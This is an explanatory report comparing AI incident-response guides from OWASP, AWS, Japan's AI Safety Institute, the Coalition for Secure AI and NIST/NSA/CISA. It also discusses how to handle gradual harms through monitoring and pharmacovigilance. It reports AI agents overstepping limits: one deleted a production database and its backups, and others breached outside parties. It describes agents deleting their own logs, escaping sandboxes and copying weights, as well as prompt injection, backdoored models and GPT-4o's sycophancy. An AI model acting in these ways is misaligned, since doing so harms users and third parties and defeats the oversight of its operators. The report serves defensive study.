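Other guides concentrate on diagnosis. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide*, published in July 2025 by the software security non-profit OWASP, organises diagnosis by layer of the AI stack. This makes sense because a team that checks the model, the system prompt and the retrieval store separately is less likely to blame the model when the fault is in a retrieved document.

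Amazon Web Services takes a similar approach in *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* (2024). Responders work through seven subjects: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation (who called the model, and how), private data, and agency (what the application can do on someone's behalf). These subjects suit an intrusion, where someone with stolen credentials has to get in and may alter a data source or run up a bill by calling the model. But most of them concern what a person changed or accessed, so responders could check all seven and find nothing wrong when an unaltered model fails by itself.

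### Japan's approach: see more, stop less

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) covers such failures explicitly. It defines an AI incident, which need not involve an attacker, as behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate. The institute adds that people may not recognise an AI incident when it happens, and that in many cases the security team will detect it as a cybersecurity incident and find the AI cause later. This strengthens the case for a single reporting channel.

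The intended readers include executives, security teams, people who run AI systems and policymakers. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants them to keep their existing lifecycle. It uses the four phases of Revision 2, which it attributes to Revision 3, and adds two measures of an organisation's readiness. Observability is how well people can see what the system is doing and why, and it belongs to detection and analysis. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the harm, and it belongs to containment, eradication and recovery.

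An organisation that can observe a fault but has no means of intervening can only watch the damage continue, while one that can intervene but can't find the cause tends to shut down too much. The institute gives the example of a retrieval store that accidentally contains personal information. If the team can't isolate the file, it may have to switch off the whole service.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's main instruction is to contain the smallest unit that will stop the harm. Conventional responders isolate a server or an account. For an AI system, the institute suggests cutting off one outside service, stopping one module of an agent, blocking the agent's writes to memory or switching to another model. It also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. This is good advice if the team knows where the fault is, but early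 in an incident it may not, and a narrow containment measure could leave the real cause running.

The Japan AI Safety Institute writes that fixed responses fail because AI updates itself and evolves during operation. That is true of some systems, but in a typical assistant built on a language model, the weights stay the same until someone installs a new version. The memory, documents and outside services do change from day to day, but responders can keep records of all of these, so the problem may be more manageable than the institute suggests.

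The institute's longer-term plan is also much more ambitious than anything in the other guides. An "AI as an Incident Judge" would work out the cause of an incident, choose the smallest effective containment measure and send it to software to carry out. In one of the institute's scenarios, a company trains a model on mislabelled data, and the AI judge finds the data and restores the model before any person gets involved.

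Speed would be valuable when an agent can do damage in seconds. But another AI system would make the decision, with the power to stop parts of a business, and the institute gives no evidence of how often it would be wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI is more cautious, even about the much smaller role of analysing evidence. It warns that attackers may target AI tools used for this, and recommends running them in isolated environments.

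### How the two fullest guides compare

CISA's playbook is about sharing information, so the comparison below leaves it out.

| | Coalition for Secure AI | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions as well as attacks | Several appear among the incident types, but the scope note excludes safety, bias and hallucination | Yes, if the behaviour exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate |
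| Who may shut a system down | The incident commander decides and an AI engineer acts | No named role; a future AI judge would choose containment measures |
| Removing a fault from the weights | Return to an earlier version or retrain, with no detailed procedure | Switch models, remove bad training data or retrain, with no detailed procedure |
| Criteria for closing an incident | Calls for verification criteria and approvals, but sets none | None |
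| Level of detail | Checklists, a responsibility chart and six sample playbooks | A concept, with implementation guides to follow |

The two guides differ most on what the process should include and agree most on what to do about a faulty model. Neither gives a detailed method for repairing the weights or a standard for deciding whether the repair worked. A security team that adopted both would have much better containment options than before, but would still have to work out those last steps itself.

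### Has anyone tested them?

The public evidence for these playbooks is weak. CISA brought practitioners together before it finished its playbook, but the Japan AI Safety Institute relies on three invented scenarios, each told with and without its system. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a call-centre assistant's list of frequently asked questions, and the assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. Without the institute's system, the warehouse falls into disarray, the model's developer and the company that fine-tuned it both report nothing wrong, and the firm suspends its AI. With the system, software detects the edit and switches to a backup list. The scenarios explain the idea well, but the institute assumes that the detection works.

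Most of the Coalition for Secure AI's case studies, some of which have tables headed "Real World Cases", summarise research attacks. The medical agent that the MINJA attack manipulated, for example, ran on collections of hospital records that researchers use for experiments. Such research shows that the attacks are possible, but not whether a team following the matching playbook would stop one.

The sample playbooks give some reason to doubt that anyone has run them. In its description of CACAO, the Coalition for Secure AI lists eight types of playbook and eight types of workflow step. Five of the six samples have the type "incident-response" and contain steps of the type "decision", but neither type is on those lists. Software that enforced the format strictly would probably reject these five, and a trial run would have exposed the mismatch. A person could still follow them, and an engineer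 could correct them fairly easily.

The Coalition for Secure AI does recommend testing that would help: quarterly tabletop exercises, hands-on drills that measure response times, and simulated attacks by a red team (testers who play the attacker). Its Capital One case study is a good argument for all three. By the coalition's account, the bank had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and had logs of the intrusion, yet it learned from an outsider that data on more than 106 million people had been stolen.

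## The case for treating AI failures without an attacker as a separate kind of incident

Once Capital One learned of the theft, it was clearly a security incident, but people can often dispute whether an AI failure is one. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents in 2021 and found that only about one in twenty involved an attacker.

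Brennen, who heads applied research at In-Q-Tel, sorts the causes of AI failures into two groups. Intentional causes include data poisoning, model theft and backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model). Unintentional causes include discrimination, user error, decisions the system had no authority to make, and data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the data the model learned from. Security staff train for intentional attacks, but few would look for discrimination or drift, and many could reasonably say that it wasn't their job.

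In-Q-Tel wrote a guidebook in 2024 to connect ordinary security response with AI failures. The guidebook defines an AI incident as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system harms people or property, or could do so. This covers a biased model that no one has attacked. Read strictly, however, it excludes the theft of a model's weights if the model keeps behaving as expected, so an organisation would need to use this definition alongside its security definition.

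### A secure system can still do harm

In one of In-Q-Tel's role-play exercises, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes. The tool is being used to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real.

An AI tool can give a wrong verdict even when nobody has broken in, its files match their hashes, it answers every request, and only authorised people have used it. An organisation that starts its incident response only when a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability won't respond to this failure, and the people who rely on the tool may go on trusting its verdict. This is the main argument for a separate category.

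An organisation that had added harmful malfunctions to its incident criteria, as the retailer did, would declare the deepfake case an incident. But its responders would then face a list of questions about an intruder, such as how he got in and which accounts he used, which wouldn't help them decide whether to believe the tool. They need to know which kinds of video it gets wrong, how often, and who has already acted on its results. The people who built and tested the tool can find that out, but they may not be on the incident team.

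The investigation may also take much longer. Brennen warns that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Every system should therefore have a Short-Term Containment Plan before deployment, Brennen recommends, setting out what to do with the system in the meantime. For the deepfake tool, the plan might be to have two human analysts check every verdict, or to withdraw the tool and accept slower answers. A security team makes the same kind of decision about an infected server, but it can usually expect to replace the server with a clean one, while the owners of a biased model may have no better alternative.

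Brennen also lists nine topics that an AI incident response policy should cover. Most of them could come from any security plan: who takes part, who decides, who is accountable, how to preserve evidence and how to communicate. The clearest addition is a procedure for reproducing and verifying the incident. Another topic is whether to watch a problem or stop it, a choice that security teams already face but that is different when there is no attacker. Responders sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn what he is after, but watching a biased tool means letting it make more bad decisions to collect examples.

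In-Q-Tel's material therefore supports a separate trigger and a different investigation. It gives much less reason to build a whole new process.

### What NIST proposed at its May 2026 workshop

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards, frameworks and technical kit of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In the invitation, NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk".

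Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two kinds. In an AI cybersecurity incident, an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. In an AI-induced incident, an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm without such a compromise. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations, failures in critical infrastructure, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted.

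Raunak and Cihon's category of AI-induced incidents includes misuse as well as accidents. For example, a criminal might get a model's help with a bioweapon, or a state might run hacking operations through several accounts at an AI provider. In these cases, an adversary uses the model without breaking into it.

That grouping makes sense for deciding whether the model's security has failed, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. A provider can close the accounts of someone who misuses its model and look for their other accounts, but a hallucination has no account behind it to close. *Preparing IR for AI Incidents with Gerard Johansen*, a webcast for security staff from the training company Antisyphon, separates the two, with classes for attackers' use of AI, attacks on generative AI, and incidents that arise internally. Responders would probably find this division easier to work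 with.

The proposed scope is also narrower than it first appears. Raunak and Cihon suggest recommendations for misuse and malfunction that focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". That might include a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but probably not a shop's chatbot that promises the wrong refunds, even though failures of that size must be far more common.

### The November report and a possible Part B

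NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November 2026. The report's title uses the term "SI incident management" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. In these documents, SI generally means present-day AI, not a machine smarter than every human.

According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a revision of SP 800-61 with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Both kinds of incident would stay in the guide that security teams already use, but the instructions for handling them could differ. NIST hasn't committed to Part B or set deadlines for any of the work.

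NIST writes in the report that traditional lifecycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI". According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the reasons are mostly the problems Lambros raised about agents: monitoring misses the signs, containment stops at one machine, and investigators can't reproduce the behaviour.

An agent under an attacker's control would cause all these difficulties too. They are good reasons to rewrite the instructions in SP 800-61, but weaker reasons to divide the guide by whether there was an attacker.

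Some of the participants' other concerns also apply to both parts. Investigators want to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use, which may contain sensitive information the organisation must protect. Resellers, cloud companies and model providers may hold the technical records, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

The report records the views of informed people, and NIST didn't use the workshop to compare the two approaches in practice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report, describes the findings as a basis for further work, including possible new resources for model developers and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans a standing community of interest, whose exercises could help show which gaps matter most.

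### The Key Practices and the control incident

US agencies had already defined one type of failure without an attacker two weeks earlier. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, sets several conditions that an event has to meet to count as a control incident:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor any adversary directed those actions.
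- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight of it.

The operator's limits can be implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident without breaking a written rule. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

A control near-miss is an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, it would probably count if an operator discovered that a misconfigured gateway had left a test agent one step from the open internet, even if the agent never took that step.

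NIST, NSA and CISA contrast a control incident with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. An agent may cause only a control incident if it makes an unauthorised payment through an account the operator gave it, or moves a robot arm in a way nobody approved.

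The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although the agencies say the practices may also suit deployers. CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models.

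The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages. The table draws on their text and on the summary in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access for each agent; a short list of permitted network addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, a channel for reports from third parties |
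| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Watching the model, harness, host machine and network; tripwires outside the agent's permitted area |
| Detect | 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Simulated attacks on the monitors; logs that agents can't alter |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeping what investigators need to reconstruct the agent's actions |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Stopping the agent and pausing similar ones |
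| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restarting | Proving that the controls work |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Telling organisations whose systems the agent compromised |
| Report | 9. Notification of government | Meeting legal duties, then sharing more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Public information | Publishing details where appropriate |

This new category of incident uses almost entirely the existing process. Of the ten technical controls listed under the first practice, eight carry codes from CSF 2.0 and another cites SP 800-61. For example, the mechanism for stopping a runaway agent comes under RS.MI-01, the same outcome that covers removing a poisoned refund page. The only control with no such reference is the advice to tell agents clearly what their task includes and which limits apply, which are instructions nobody writes for a server.

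NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams assume much the same about intruders. An agent that escapes its sandbox has no attacker behind it, but responders can treat the agent itself as the intruder, and most of their usual methods will work. Those methods don't help with a biased deepfake detector, which isn't trying to gain access to anything. The phrase "failure without an attacker" therefore covers two different problems, and the Key Practices deal with the one closer to ordinary security.

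### Three cases that test the definition

Prompt injection is the simplest case. If an email agent forwards customer records because an attacker's message contained hidden instructions, the company has a cybersecurity incident, as the retailer would with a hidden command in its help page. This classification seems right because responders need to find the attacker's message and block others like it.

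But suppose the agent then deletes its own activity log. The message didn't contain that instruction, and the deletion weakens human oversight, so it looks like a control incident in its own right. The agencies allow for this by writing only that injected actions aren't the "primary cause" of a control incident. They are less clear about cases where one agent, acting on its own, persuades another to exceed its task. The second agent followed instructions, but it is uncertain whether the first counts as an adversarial source.

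A backdoored model is harder to classify. For example, a coding agent might work normally until a certain phrase appears in a file, then copy passwords to an outside address. If someone planted that behaviour, the agencies treat it as instructed. If training produced it by accident, the company has a control incident. The two agents could behave identically, so investigators would need the model's lineage, meaning the record of the data and earlier models that went into it, to tell them apart. A deployer that rents the model usually doesn't have that record, so the question might take weeks to settle or never be settled.

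An AI agent can exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during routine work and responded by deleting an entire production database and the backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them.

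This is a control incident if the operator's limits include implicit ones. No technical control forbade the deletion, but everyone involved would have understood that fixing a login problem didn't include destroying the company's data. It is less clear whether the deletion also meets the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. The database lost its integrity and availability, but the first half of the definition requires an absence of lawful authority, which is debatable given the agent's permissions. The other half covers violations of law or of a security or use policy, so the answer could depend on whether the deletion broke a policy that PocketOS already had. PocketOS is a fairly good argument for the new term because the term also covers implicit limits.

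In the other two cases, however, the classification depends on why the agent acted, which responders often learn last. Making them choose between two processes on the first day would therefore be a mistake. A team can declare an incident based on what the agent did, stop the agent, and decide afterwards which kind of incident it was. The practices don't prevent this, and the label would still be useful for statistics, contracts and reports to the government.

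### Victims and credentials

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* is the sharpest published criticism. Its argument deserves an answer, even though its author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, and many of the recommendations concern the identity and cloud logs that security companies help customers use.

By the author's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026. The true number is probably over 80, based on a personal tally. About half of the incidents affected an outside party. The victims included the model-sharing company Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and 15 systems that installed a malicious software package. None of them was training or evaluating an agent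 at the time, so the Key Practices were mainly written for others.

The other complaint is that the Key Practices tell operators to monitor the model, harness, host and network, but leave out the identity layer, which consists of the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts in other systems. The author argues that the receiving system writes its own log of each login, so an agent that tampers with its local records can't easily change that log.

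The practices do mention victims. Operators should notify them, including third parties that were only a stepping stone to the final target, and should set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Victims also already have a response guide, SP 800-61. It applies whether a person or an agent broke in because, as TechRadar's contributor agrees, the event is an ordinary intrusion for the victim.

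This reply works only if victims learn of a breach while they still have the records needed to investigate it. The contributor writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. If a victim keeps logs for 90 days, which the contributor calls typical, the first delay leaves six days to save the evidence and the second leaves none.

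The agencies partly answer the criticism about the identity layer. They list credential management among the basics of preparation and tell operators to limit each agent's access. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer readers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. These measures restrict what an agent can do with its credentials, but the agencies' list of things to watch still omits identity logs, so that part of the criticism is correct. The agencies could fix this by adding identity logs to the list.

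Deployers can also consult *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the NSA and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued on 30 April 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists excessive privileges and unclear accountability among the risks the guidance covers. The NSA encourages organisations that use agents to review it. But as Edwards describes it, the guidance is about designing, deploying and operating agents securely, so it would have been more useful to a company in PocketOS's position before the deletion than after it.

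Deployers seem to need a way to respond after an AI failure has happened. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences such as exposed data or disrupted operations. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate attacks from malfunctions, but it suggests that the incidents aren't confined to a few laboratories.

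### When the operator can no longer stop the system

Some planners are concerned with a much worse event, loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report covers failures that could spread through essential services and infrastructure, and it calls for comprehensive emergency response protocols.

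Like the start of the ordinary lifecycle, their approach has organisations agree in advance who will do what and then respond according to the plan. Their threshold is far higher than that in the Key Practices. If an agent leaves its sandbox and a monitor shuts it down seconds later, the operator may still have had a control incident, but oversight worked.

Containment methods from cyber incident response are difficult to adapt to AI failures. A security team can normally disconnect a compromised machine because its employer owns the machine. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. If an agent had already used such a channel, the copy might be running on someone else's computers in another country, where the operator couldn't shut it down. An emergency plan would have to include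 cloud companies, network operators and governments from the beginning, and settle who can give orders to whom.

Speed is another problem. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, which would leave little time to discuss shutting down an essential service. The Key Practices recommend a written policy with intended responses to defined scenarios, and software that can enforce it automatically. Planners would then make the hardest decisions in the preparation phase, before anyone knows exactly what the emergency will look like. They also have no record of past catastrophes of this kind to check a plan against, so for now they have to rely on drills.

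## The case that discrete phases do not fit gradual and widespread failures

Some AI failures develop so slowly that nobody ever declares an incident. A hiring model might drift as the pool of applicants changes, rejecting slightly more qualified women each quarter, or a chatbot might agree with its users a little too readily. According to MeriTalk, NIST warned only that lifecycles "may fracture". Supporters of the most radical view go further and would stop relying on discrete phases for such harms, watching for them continuously instead.

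*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes cases that editors of the database, a public collection of reported harms, struggle to date. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the discriminatory parts entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care.

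There may also be no single affected machine. Otherwise unrelated organisations can fail together if they rely on the same AI supplier. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this common-mode risk in *SoK*. Each organisation might see only a few odd answers.

Containment is difficult because the harm may already be done before anyone investigates. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a warning from Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. Stopping the system prevents further decisions but doesn't undo the earlier ones, so switching off the Dutch algorithm would not have returned any children to their homes.

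Some harm is visible only in aggregate. Paeth and colleagues cite a report that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer suffered harm, even if the overall effect on politics was bad. Incident reporting rules mostly don't address this problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding small incidents together.

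Incident databases also tend to miss gradual harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them also requires it to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce an event to report. This supports the argument, but it also means that these databases cannot show how common gradual harm is.

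### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people when it should not have. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

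OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

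Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out new models by hand, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

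OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which the company says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

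In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised that account as "relatively thin". When OpenAI published a second account on 2 May, he compared it on his blog that day to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

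The second account set out changes to the launch review. OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy to the evaluations it runs before deployment
- give more weight to testing by hand, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

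Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake. Neither gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed.

### Placing the episode on the lifecycle

The table uses the steps of the SANS cycle.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Nearest step | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Testers said the model felt off; OpenAI launched it | Preparation or identification | Poorly: the warning came before there was an incident |
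| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update | Start of the incident | Clear in hindsight, but it looked like a routine update |
| 26–27 April | Staff watched usage and feedback | Identification | Fairly well, though they had no set threshold |
| Late on 27 April | Staff changed the system prompt | Containment | Well: it was a quick measure that left the cause in place |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restored the earlier version | Containment, eradication and recovery | One action covered three steps |
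| 29 April–2 May | OpenAI published its accounts and planned changes | Lessons learned | Well |
| Afterwards | Some users may still have felt the effects | None | The lifecycle has no step for them |

Much of this episode fits discrete phases, so it is weak support for abandoning them. The update had a release date, OpenAI had kept the previous version, and someone had the authority to restore it. The overlap on 28 April is also a weak objection to phases, because Revision 2 already put containment, eradication and recovery in one phase.

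The launch decision fits the discrete phases less well. A responder normally asks whether something bad is happening, while OpenAI had to decide whether a vague impression justified holding back a product that users liked. The A/B test was a poor guide because people may enjoy flattery that harms them. For the same reason, a company can't rely on customer complaints to reveal this failure, although they did reveal the retailer's false refund policy.

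The rollback also did not clearly end the episode. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update. The rollback returned users to an earlier level of sycophancy, and neither account shows that this level was safe. If the same change had arrived in a dozen small updates, there might have been no single day when the problem became obvious.

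### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Later work on chatbots and mental health focuses on this slower kind of failure. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians see a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. Others sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people, even when no individual message looks unsafe. *Technological folie à deux* describes a theoretical risk that a chatbot and its user can amplify each other's beliefs, particularly over long periods.

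Many chatbots have safeguards designed to detect a crisis, such as a message about suicide. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that these often activate after harm has begun to accumulate. In incident response terms, they detect the last event in a series and miss the earlier ones.

The evidence of actual harm is worrying but hard to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 95 accounts from people who reported harm to their own mental health and 90 from their relatives, partners or friends. Respondents often described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to validate them, and intensive use. Because they chose to take part, the survey can't show how often this happens. The cause is also uncertain, as *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that existing symptoms may drive unhealthy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse.

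*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes news reports of suicides, often of teenagers, after exchanges with chatbots that could run to thousands of messages. Bereaved families have filed wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. The allegations illustrate the difficulty for a responder, who would have to decide which of several thousand messages was the incident.

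None of this isolates the effect of the April update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the update in response to a *New York Times* article about a chatbot whose answers sent people "spiraling", but that doesn't show that one faulty version caused their problems. If the harm comes from months of ordinary use, restoring the previous week's model won't end it.

### Continuous monitoring with thresholds

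One alternative is to measure a system's behaviour continuously and agree in advance which results require action. In health care, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before deployment. The plan should record the system's baseline performance, alert thresholds, how often someone reviews the results, who is responsible, and the criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the system.

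As a hypothetical example, a chatbot provider might have reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen conversations each week in which a user asks for an opinion on a risky plan. If the chatbot wrongly endorses 4% of the plans at launch, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.6 percentage points, so a later result of 6% is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider could investigate at 6% and restore an earlier version at 10%.

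If the provider compares each update only with the one before, twelve updates that each add half a percentage point will raise the rate from 4% to 10% without any of them standing out. The provider also has to compare each update with the original rate.

A stricter option is to make approval expire. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for health systems that change as they learn and can't be monitored properly. Each system would get a short licence and have to pass validation again when it ran out. This would force a review even if nobody had detected a failure, though it would be expensive for products that change every few weeks.

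Thresholds work only for harms that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's launch process in April 2025 had no sycophancy evaluation, so there was no sycophancy score that could have crossed a threshold. A system that accepts open-ended reports can catch problems that nobody predicted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this as one reason for adverse event reporting in AI, following a recommendation by the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

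### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have decades of experience with such reports. Trials before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, so rare side effects may appear only once a drug is on sale. Finding them is called pharmacovigilance. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting it to AI, mainly in health care, and credits Embi with coining "algorithmovigilance" in 2021.

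Under the proposal, anyone in contact with an AI system, including patients, clinicians and developers, could report a suspected adverse reaction. The report would record the system's version, the events leading up to the error and the setting. Developers would also publish periodic safety updates, as drug makers do. For drugs, assessors grade how likely the product is to have caused the reaction, on a scale that includes "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". A report can be useful before they settle the cause.

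Several proposals would apply the idea to chatbots, with different recipients for the reports:

- *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) would adapt the Yellow Card scheme, through which the UK medicines regulator collects reports of drug reactions.
- *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and their families.
- *Engagement-Optimized Care* would make companies report to US state attorneys general, including warning signs that come before a crisis and the error rates of their detectors.

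Drug safety also has standard frequency bands. A side effect is "common" if it affects between one in 100 and one in ten patients, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than one in 10,000. These bands could mislead people about a product as widely used as ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in 2025. One in 10,000 of them would have been 50,000 people. A threshold for a chatbot should therefore include the number of people affected and the severity of the harm, as well as the rate.

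Reports alone aren't enough to calculate a rate, which also requires knowing how many people used the system and how much. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that health studies routinely measure people's exposure to AI, as they do diet and screen time. That would let researchers compare users with non-users without relying entirely on companies' private data.

One important difference from drugs is that a tablet contains the same compound from month to month, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. A user who reports harm after six months may have talked to several versions without knowing it. Investigators of a drug reaction can stop the drug and see whether the symptoms go away. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error and testing which component caused it. This should work for a misread scan, but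 it would be much harder for a belief that developed over thousands of messages.

### Phases for a kind of harm

Public-health agencies also track diseases without knowing the true number of cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses their methods to monitor AI incidents. It keeps the idea of phases but applies it to a whole class of harm, such as self-driving car crashes, rather than to one organisation's response.

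Their numerical rules use two measurements. Risk is how far the month's incident level lies from its long-run average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the level normally varies). Trend is the slope over three months. These are the rules for self-driving cars:

| Phase | Risk | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | – |
| Rare occurrence | Below −0.3 | Above 0.05 |
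| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Any | Above 0.05 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | 0.3 or higher | 0.05 or lower |
| Endemic and mitigated | From −0.3 to just under 0.3 | 0.05 or lower |
| Rare and mitigated | Below −0.3 | 0.05 or lower |

Rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase would call for immediate investigation, while passive monitoring might be enough for a rare harm. The rules need refining, because a low but rising level of incidents meets the criteria for both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion".

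The larger problem is the data. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the phases they got from those reports with the phases they got from media reports in the AI Incident Database. The two matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They conclude that a statistical model isn't enough and that experts should decide the phase, using the model as one input. That seems sensible, but they demonstrated it for self-driving cars by interpreting the incident reports themselves, not by testing it with an independent panel.

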